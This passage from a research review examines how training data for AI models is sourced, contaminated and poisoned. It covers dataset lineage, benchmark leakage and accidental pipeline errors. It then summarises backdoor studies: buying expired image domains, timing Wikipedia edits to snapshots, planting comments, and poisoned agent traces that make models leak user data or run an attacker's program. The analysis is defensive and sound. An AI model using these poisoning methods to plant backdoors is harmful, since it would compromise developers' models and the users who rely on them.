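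Li and colleagues state that the method cannot recover a source that the builders failed to report or deliberately concealed. This is its most important limit for poisoning, because someone who planted data would have every reason to leave that source out. A clean-looking ancestry is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no hostile source, although a suspicious ancestor is still worth knowing about.

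### Copies and test questions that nobody meant to include

Li and colleagues used the graph to look for datasets that had taken in the same material by two routes. They counted only exact copies, in which the instruction, any input and the answer all matched. The redundancy rate was above 1% in 17 of the 83 datasets and highest in open-instruct-v1, at 46.48%. According to the graph, its builder had included both the Self-Instruct dataset and Alpaca, which draws on Self-Instruct.

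Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a mathematics dataset, includes OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which itself contains material from OpenR1-Math-220k. A developer who stopped trusting OpenR1-Math-220k and deleted only the files taken directly from it would leave behind whatever had arrived through Light-R1-SFTData. The burns page from the previous section would pose the same problem if one supplier had copied it from the other.

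Li and colleagues also searched the training datasets for questions from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Builders try to keep these questions out of training data because a model that has seen them gets an inflated score. The researchers again required exact matches, this time of the question and its input, and found leaked questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets.

Caco-1.3M, a training set for reasoning problems, is the clearest case. It includes two datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, that had directly taken in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,406 olympiad-level mathematics questions. As a result, 1,672 of the benchmark's questions (37.95%) appear in Caco-1.3M, although its builders did not include Omni-MATH itself. If Caco-1.3M has the 1.3 million records its name suggests, the leaked questions make up only about 0.13% of it.

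Other benchmarks travelled further. The table follows some of them along routes in the graph, with the number of exact matches at each stage.

| Benchmark | Dataset that included it directly | Next dataset | Later dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (799 questions) | Open-Platypus: 564 | OpenHermes-2.5: 498 | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 371 |
| TheoremQA (799 questions) | MathInstruct: 535 | OpenThoughts2-1M: 71 | OmniThought-0528: 35 |
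| SciBench (690 questions) | Open-Platypus: 526 | OpenHermes-2.5: 456 | |
| LiveCodeBench (101 questions) | DeepCoder-Preview: 89 | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 45 | |

The share of TheoremQA questions kept from a parent dataset varies widely. OpenHermes-2.5 has 88% as many as Open-Platypus, while OpenThoughts2-1M has only 13% as many as MathInstruct. We cannot tell from the counts whether a filter removed the missing questions, the builder sampled only part of the parent dataset, or someone reworded the questions so that they no longer matched.

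The graph also does not account for all the matching questions. Li and colleagues give two routes by which Omni-MATH questions could have reached Fast-Math-R1-SFT, and both pass through Light-R1-SFTData. But Light-R1-SFTData contains 122 of the questions, while Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214. At least 92 must have come another way or appeared in Light-R1-SFTData with slightly different wording. Olympiad questions circulate widely, so an unlisted route is quite plausible. For the same reason, finding a question in both a dataset and its plausible ancestor does not prove that the question came from that ancestor.

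### What the leaked questions imply about planted ones

The leaked questions happen to show how poisoned records could spread between datasets. Someone put recognisable questions into one dataset, and other people carried them into further datasets while selecting, filtering and reformatting the material. Many came through with their wording intact, even though the builders had good reason to keep them out. A planted question that looked just as ordinary would have gone through the same handling, which doesn't depend on why a question was first added.

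The comparison has weak points, though. Li and colleagues matched only questions, and builders of post-training data often keep a question but have a stronger model write a new answer. That step would probably remove any harmful content an attacker had put in the original answer. A trigger phrase in the question could survive, but it would have little effect without the planted response. Benchmark questions are also the kind of well-written material that quality filters are meant to keep, while a clumsy poison might be filtered out. The researchers did not train models to see what the leaked records did to them, so the study is evidence that records spread between datasets, but not that they cause harm.

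The lineage in these cases was also recoverable, since the agents pieced it together from public documents, so the leaks can't readily be blamed on lost provenance. Caco-1.3M's builders could in principle have found Omni-MATH by reading the documentation of the two datasets they used. The questions spread because nobody had assembled the record, or because nobody had checked it against a list of benchmarks. Even with a perfect lineage graph, a developer looking for poison would be worse off than the researchers, who already had every test question to search for. No such list exists for planted records that nobody has yet discovered.

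### What laboratories disclose about their own data

Most of these studies concern data that anyone can download, whereas leading laboratories assemble their own pretraining data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined what developers disclose about this data for 41 releases from 17 model families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria from an existing transparency index. A language model made the first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources.

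Of the 41 releases, 27 provided the model's weights (its trained parameters) but little of the data or code behind them. Of these 27, 23 met the criterion for stating how much data was used, five for describing how it was acquired, and one for naming the main public datasets. None met the criterion for giving a breakdown by subject area. The other 14 releases, such as OLMo, included the training code and enough data or information for outsiders to repeat the work. They scored much higher, but only three gave the breakdown by subject area. An outsider with the data can in principle work out the breakdown, but this takes far more effort than reading it in a report.

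Disclosure has not improved steadily. When Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. A falling score can mean less information about provenance, as with Llama. The report on the first Llama model named its data sources and the proportion of training data drawn from each. Later Llama reports give broader descriptions or proportions by category, with no equivalent list of sources, although the Llama 3.1 report explains in more detail how Meta processed the data.

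Islam and Zaman gave no credit when a new report omitted information, even if the developer was still using the data described in an earlier report, so a low score does not show that a laboratory lost or hid anything. All 41 models have downloadable weights, so the scores do not cover the closed models that companies offer only as a service. For those, Islam and Zaman cite a 2024 study of OpenAI's documentation for its GPT models, which found that descriptions of the models' limitations had become clearer while information about their development had become more opaque.

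A developer may also keep records that it does not publish. To draw a chosen proportion of training data from each category, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, engineers need the data sorted by category when they sample it. They may well have kept finer labels too, but the public reports do not show whether they have a source label for every record or only a name for each folder. If such labels exist, the laboratory can use them to investigate its own model, but people who build on the released model cannot. The laboratory's private records of a public dataset it downloaded can go back no further than the documentation that came with the download, unless its staff trace the earlier sources themselves.

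## How errors pass through data pipelines unnoticed

A developer who lacks origin records may still notice bad data from its effects. Accidental faults give some idea of how often that happens, because faulty data regularly gets into training sets without anyone trying to hide it. If developers overlook these faults for months or years, they may overlook planted ones too, though attacks could be either harder or easier to spot.

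### Common faults and their delayed symptoms

A data pipeline is the series of programs that collects data, cleans and merges it, and feeds it to a model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes. Three are faults in the data (poor quality, changed formats and changed upstream sources), and the other three involve infrastructure, scheduling and model training. The paper proposes a design for repair software and doesn't measure how common each class is. Real examples come from two interview studies, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) and *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022).

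- Changed formats: a robotics developer lost four months of medical data, partly because collaborators had changed its layout without understanding the context.
- Changed upstream sources: people collecting wildlife data forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes.
- Missing records or values: half the values in one field were absent for a "long time" before an engineer noticed.
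- Wrong labels: four of the 18 engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues mentioned accidentally flipped labels, where "yes" becomes "no" and the reverse.

Duplicated records belong on this list too, and the chest X-ray collections described below had many.

Eshun and colleagues point out that the symptom of an error usually appears several steps after its cause. Suppose a hospital renames its column `smoker` to `tobacco_use`. The merging program looks for the old name, finds nothing, and leaves the field empty for that hospital's patients. A cleaning program then fills the empty fields with the most common value, "no". Every value is present and valid, so a check for gaps or impossible entries will pass. The model learns from a large group of smokers recorded as non-smokers, and a doctor at a different hospital may be the first to notice odd predictions, months later.

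Each program in this example did what its programmer intended. The cleaning step turned a fault that a simple check would catch into one that the check would miss. Shankar and colleagues call obvious faults, such as a negative age, "hard" errors. "Soft" errors, such as a few missing values, still allow reasonable predictions and are much harder to catch. If the merged table doesn't say which hospital supplied each patient, the only visible sign of the renamed column may be a slightly weaker link between smoking and disease across the whole dataset.

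### What practitioners report

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, farming and wildlife protection. The researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a growing series of harmful effects. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two to three years to appear, typically after the system was in use.

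Of the interviewees, 20.8% described cascades that began with poor documentation between organisations. They usually discovered the cascades by going through records by hand, often by chance. One clean-energy developer had to guess what the timestamps on some power-plant data meant, and the plant data turned out not to match the satellite data. By contrast, an aquaculture team kept field notes so detailed that they recorded when someone took a lunch break, which later helped the team diagnose a fault and save much of a dataset.

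The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who had a failure to report, not the share of errors that went unnoticed. Interviewees could only describe errors that someone had eventually found, and they had little reason to mention those that routine checks caught quickly. Most of them also collected their data from scratch, often through overworked nurses, farmers or rangers, so their experience may not apply to a laboratory that downloads web pages.

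Monitoring software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had set up alerts on individual columns of data, and many complained of constant false alarms. One typically ignored most alerts and estimated that about 90% needed no immediate action. Another, in finance, waited at least two weeks to learn whether the model's predictions had been right. A colleague happened to catch one case of the flipped labels mentioned above while reading a large code change. The engineer who described it thought the error would otherwise have been "almost impossible to discover", since it would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

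A more recent study, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), suggests that these difficulties persist in organisations that take data seriously. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, conducted between April and June 2026, about how they define, check and come to trust their data. Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems. The interviewees judged data by whether it suited a particular use, and one said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". But different teams owned the sources, the models and the checks, and no one owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

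One engineer in the study works with laser scans of roads. If an annotator puts a lane marking in the wrong place, the automatic check can't detect it, and there are too many scans for people to inspect them all. The team therefore trains a model on the annotations and looks for records where the model's output disagrees strongly with the label. This finds many mistakes, but Gopinath and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the model learned from annotations of the same kind and may have learned the same mistakes. Poisoned records could escape detection in the same way, because once a model has learned a planted association, its output may no longer disagree with their labels.

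Missing data can be even harder to notice, since there is nothing to inspect. A product owner in the same study described a dataset of 10,000 car crashes that looked comprehensive. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so the dataset lacked the 10% of crashes that, by the product owner's estimate, account for 95% of fatal accidents.

Gopinath and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Their study is good evidence of how defects go unnoticed, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

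### Which errors do the most damage

Interviews can't separate the effect of one fault from everything else happening in a project. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolates these effects experimentally with a program called Savage, which searches for plausible errors that damage a pipeline as much as possible. The researchers used it on tables of data, such as census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year.

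The search works as follows:

1. The user picks a type of error: missing values, wrong labels, or selection bias (leaving out whole records).
2. Savage picks columns, such as age and occupation, that will determine which rows to corrupt. It keeps the most damaging choices and tries adding another column to each.
3. For each choice of columns, it adjusts the details, such as the age range and the probability of an error, while staying within a limit on the share of rows affected.
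4. It corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline including any cleaning tools, and measures the finished model on separate test data. The result guides the next attempt.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. One experiment used the income data, a simple model and an automated cleaning tool to compare Savage's missing values with random corruption and two existing poisoning attacks. For the random baseline, the researchers made 100 attempts and kept the worst result.

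| Corruption method | AUC, 10% corrupted | AUC, 30% corrupted | AUC, 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Back Gradient (poisoning) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient Cancelling (poisoning) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Savage | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Random errors made no visible difference to the model even when they affected half the rows, while patterned errors in 10% of rows reduced it almost to guessing. The amount of bad data therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does.

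Wrong labels and selection bias did more damage than missing values. On the income data, corrupting 15% of rows with either error lowered the AUC below 0.6 with every cleaning method tested, a worse result than with 30% missing values. On a dataset for predicting employee resignations, corrupting 25% of rows with either error lowered the AUC below 0.45, about as bad as with 50% missing values.

Damaging error patterns can be ordinary. In a diabetes dataset, Savage deleted values for patients who had diabetes but had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. The model's F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 when 10% of the data was affected, and to 0.36 when 30% was. Error patterns that earlier researchers had written by hand left the score at about 0.87 in both cases, so those researchers had badly underestimated the worst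 case.

Zhu and colleagues picked 20 groups of people at random and tried to worsen the model's predictions for each. In more than 90% of cases, the Savage attack did over twice as much damage as an attack that only added mislabelled records within the group. They attribute the difference mainly to Savage's ability to corrupt records outside the group. An investigator who noticed poor predictions for one group and checked only that group's records could therefore miss the cause.

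These experiments measure damage rather than concealment. Anyone who tested a model on clean data would notice an AUC of 0.45, so a backdoor attacker would avoid the effects that Savage searches for. Savage also needs to rerun the pipeline many times and see the test scores, which an outside attacker usually can't do. The experiments used fairly small models and tables, and their results may not generalize well to language models.

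One of the paper's background measurements covered 398 public census tables. For 91% of the columns with gaps, the other values in a row predicted whether a value was missing, with an F1 above 0.9. Accidental errors therefore usually follow a pattern, so a reviewer who finds that one kind of record is systematically faulty can't conclude from the pattern alone that someone did it on purpose.

### The COVID-19 chest X-ray collections

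In 2020 many researchers hurried to train models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, of which 61 were relevant and documented well enough to review in detail. They concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

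Thirty-two of the 61 papers used public datasets. Anyone could upload images to many of these collections, and nobody guaranteed that the patients had COVID-19. People then combined the collections and released the results under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". The builder of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another.

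Such overlaps matter most when a developer tests the model. If the developer splits a merged dataset at random, copies of the same X-ray can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model scores well by recognising images it has already seen. Testing on a dataset from a different source is supposed to prevent this. Thirteen of the 61 papers reported such a test, but in one of them the "external" dataset included both datasets used to train the model.

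Merging also hid an age difference between the patients. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a pneumonia dataset whose patients were all children aged one to five, and the papers commonly failed to mention this. Some used a different name for the dataset, which it was given when someone posted it on Kaggle. A model trained on adults with COVID-19 and small children without it can do well by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

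These faults improved the models' scores, whereas most data faults lower them and so give someone a reason to investigate. The strongest groups of X-ray models had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%, and a team with results like that is unlikely to look for errors. Nobody found the overlap until outside reviewers asked where each dataset's images had come from.

Lost provenance contributed to the problem. If every image had kept a label naming its original collection, a short program could have found the overlaps. The uploaded images had mostly lost the technical details that hospital files contain, such as the scanner's maker, and many had been compressed. Comparing cryptographic hashes would have missed recompressed copies. Nobody has shown that anyone uploaded false images on purpose, but very little would have stopped a person who wanted to.

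### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset for training image generators, including the Stable Diffusion models. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl and published it. According to LAION (2023), it has more than 5.85 billion entries, which link to images on the public web but don't include the images themselves.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the four methods he used. Cryptographic hashes found exact copies of known illegal images. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, found altered copies, because its fingerprints stay similar when an image changes slightly. Thiel also searched for images that closely resembled known ones, and ran classifiers. These last two methods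 can find images that are not on any list, and outside organisations verified many of those candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves.

Gizmodo reports 3,226 suspected instances, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) refers to more than 1,008 instances of abusive content. Even the larger figure is about one entry in 1.8 million, so a reviewer who looked at 100,000 random entries would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of seeing any. As a share of the dataset, these entries were about three times rarer than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel's group nevertheless thought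 the images probably affected what image generators could produce.

LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that child abuse images might have got into their datasets, according to a 404 Media article preserved in the AI Incident Database. The lead engineer told a researcher that they had tried to remove such material but could give "no guarantee". Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, after receiving an advance copy of Thiel's report. Anybody could download the data for more than seven months after those public warnings began.

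Unlike the X-ray collections, LAION-5B had kept record-level provenance, with a web address for every entry, but the images stayed in the dataset anyway. Once the images were found, the researchers could report the addresses to child-protection organisations, and LAION could delete matching links from the version it released in August 2024. The addresses would have been less useful for finding the images, because the sources included mainstream social media sites as well as pornographic ones, so a developer who excluded only disreputable websites would have missed some.

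The search succeeded because child-protection organisations already had fingerprints of known abuse images. Li and colleagues also knew what to look for when they searched for benchmark questions. The cleaned dataset still depends on lists of known material, and LAION (2024) describes it as free of "known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material).

### From accidents to attacks

Attacks would probably be harder to notice than any of these accidents. Nobody designed the flipped labels or the duplicated X-rays to escape attention, and an independent test on clean data could have exposed both, but a model with a backdoor can pass that test. LAION published its filters, which is good practice, but it also lets attackers check in advance whether a planted image would get through.

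But many accidents go unnoticed because they don't matter. The engineer who ignored most alerts may have been right to do so, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that some faults could safely be left alone if they don't affect the model's performance. A developer worried about an attack has more reason to search for faults and may use tools built for the purpose. In LAION-5B, a determined search found images that random sampling would almost certainly have missed. The comparison is only partial, because those searchers had examples to match against, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has none.

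The accidents we know about are also a biased sample. They exclude every fault that nobody found and most of those that someone fixed at once, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of errors developers catch. They do give good reason to doubt routine checks, such as overall accuracy, searches for missing values and small random samples. The way to learn whether checks aimed at poison work any better is to plant some deliberately and see whether people or programs can find it.

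## How poison enters through one source and how much is needed

An attacker has to get records into a source that developers will use, and include enough of them to change the model. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly in separate experiments.

### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

When a publisher distributes an image dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

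Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the first domains had already lapsed. The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

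To measure the effect on a model, researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. They left the captions alone because someone who buys a domain controls only the image. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, which made a safety filter reject a harmless picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

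Dataset maintainers have fixed part of this problem. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes of the images, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading program. But three datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had no hashes. A source label wouldn't reveal the switch, because the web address stays the same when the domain changes owners.

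### Snapshots and comment sections

Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. Because the copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with records of how long editors had taken to revert past edits, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

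The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. As defenses, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until trusted moderators had corrected it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Even if the foundation changes how it makes future snapshots, any poison in the old ones will remain.

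An attacker can also add text to other people's websites through comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much of that text would reach a training set. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They put poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages and ran them through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

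At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The simulation replaced existing comments in saved pages, so it does not measure how many real posts websites would reject or delete. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because the page text that crawlers save does not include them.

The 250 surviving documents could come from 250 different websites, so neither a "Common Crawl" label nor a web address would isolate the attacker's records as a group. The first would put them all in one enormous source, and the second would put nearly every one in a different source.

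### Contractors, shared datasets and recorded agents

An attacker could also infiltrate a contractor that supplies post-training data, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of attacks through the web. Shared datasets are an easier route because anyone can upload one. Other builders may then copy it into their own datasets.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied attacks on agents, in this case language models that browse websites or use software tools to complete a task. Developers train agents on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. The researchers tested three points at which an attacker could interfere:

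- The dataset: the attacker supplies traces in which the agent leaks a user's private information whenever a trigger appears.
- The base model: the attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data.
- The environment: the attacker controls a web page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while producing traces for a smaller model. Hidden instructions make the teacher misbehave, and the developer's own software records this as an example to learn from.

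An attack through the base model is model poisoning, which training-data records cannot trace. Simple labels also miss attacks through the environment. The developer made the traces in-house with a trusted teacher, so a label that gives only the supplier would list the developer. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which pages and tools the teacher had used.

In the environment experiments, the researchers trained one student model on tool-use data with 200 poisoned traces (5%) and another on web-browsing data with 1,242 (2.3%). The web traces first had to pass two checks by other models. After training, the tool-use student leaked information in 100% of tasks and the web-browsing student in about 92%. Hidden instructions can fool an agent even without poisoned training, and the same instructions worked on these students 17% and 41% of the time before training. Training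 on the poisoned traces therefore made the students much more vulnerable.

### The 72 pretraining runs

Researchers used to measure the size of an attack mainly by its poisoning rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. If an attack required a fixed rate, such as 0.1%, a larger training set would require proportionally more poison, and mixing in clean data would be a defence. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

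The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight set-ups. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 runs.

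The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. It also appeared at a similar stage of training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

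A second set of experiments used the English-to-German backdoor described earlier, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model had seen. Models learn from batches of records, and packing many poisoned records into one batch made each record less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

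These experiments cover a narrow range of behaviours. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly because they could measure them during pretraining. The exact threshold between 100 and 250 documents is also unknown, and leading models have many more than 13 billion parameters.

### Why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little

Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct the model's response to it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze the problem mathematically for a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those inputs by a trigger of strength α, and mislabels them.

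If the neuron can only use fixed features of the input, the attack's success depends on πα², where π is the poisoned fraction of the data and α is the trigger strength. If it can learn a feature suited to the trigger, as real networks can, success depends on πα⁴. If the clean data grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned records stays the same, π falls to about a twentieth. The attacker then needs a trigger about 4.5 times as strong (√20) with fixed features, but only about 2.1 times as strong (the fourth root of 20) with learned features. In networks trained on small image datasets, weaker triggers also sufficed when the networks could learn features. The theory is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results because the poisoning rate matters much less than one might expect, but it still matters, so the theory does not derive a constant number of poisoned records.

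Diluting the poison with clean text works better when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with varying shares of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ was approximately *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the dataset by adding clean text halves ε, which divides Δ by about 2^*a*.

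Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the amount of poison. A small amount of poison would then move the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best setting the damage grows with the square of that distance. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. They attribute this to the influence of rare, extreme examples.

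### Fine-tuning and how long a backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model with a smaller dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed how many poisoned records they needed. A formula they fitted to the results gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that many other formulas would fit similarly well.

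They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes, the largest of which was 100,000 records. But the number depends on the training settings. In a dataset of 1,000 records, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

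Boisvert and colleagues found sharp thresholds when they poisoned agents' training data directly. In the tool-use task, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. A reviewer who removed 60% of 100 poisoned traces could therefore defeat the attack, because only 40 would remain. Removing 60% of 300 would leave 120 and probably achieve very little.

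Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in an open model. This test favoured the defender, though, because the researchers knew what they had planted and chose examples that countered it directly.

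Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors were harder to remove. Models that had learned to leak information still did so in more than 90% of tool-use tasks after fine-tuning on thousands of clean records. Poison had made up 50% of the data in the tool-use experiments and 25% in the web experiments, and these high shares may have made the models unusually hard to repair. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model trained on 5% poisoned data for completing tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed near 99.7%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so the model was not penalized for leaking data along the way.

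### Harder behaviours need more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set and then trained the models as agents that issue computer commands. They measured the behaviour after a full sequence of clean post-training.

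The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt containing the trigger and counted the prompts on which at least one try produced the command. In their most successful version of the attack, this happened on 13.1% of the prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. On a single try, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time. With the same amount of poison, a different kind of trigger reduced this model's 32-try figure from 92.7% to 10.5%, and writing the poison in a different way reduced it from 92.7% to 3.2%.

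With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes. The results with more documents are too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more. With the less effective trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at the 0.1% poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Hu and colleagues have not refuted the earlier finding, since both the behaviour and the later training differed, but 250 documents cannot be a general threshold for backdoors.

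The table gives the number of poisoned records in the main experiments.

| Work | Stage | Planted behaviour | No success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Switching to German | | 50–90 (over 80%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning (tool use) | Leaking user data | 40 | 100 (97%) |
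| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning (web browsing) | Leaking user data | | 454 (99%) |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Running an attacker's program | 250 | About 500,000 (13–93%, by model size) |

Some attackers may want to change a model's opinions rather than install a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the researchers planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a given poisoning rate, the shift before post-training was roughly the same at every model size, although the largest models had seen about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If the shift depended only on the number of poisoned records, the larger models would have shifted more, unless the effect had already levelled off. Ordinary web pages also discuss these companies,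 so clean data may counteract a planted opinion in a way it cannot counteract a rare trigger.

Post-training removed more of this preference in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their planted command. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different post-training, and neither trend can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

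### Real attempts

None of these experiments altered a model that the public uses. Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out the expired-domain attack by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements.

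In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. But websites constantly resize, replace and delete pictures, and a few thousand poisoned images would be hard to notice among so many harmless changes, so the search is weak evidence that nobody had tried to poison the dataset.

The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, openly set out to get poisoned data into AI training sets. The announcement is evidence of intent, but establishing an effect would require finding the material in a training set and connecting it to a change in a model trained on that set.

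### What merging does to the risk

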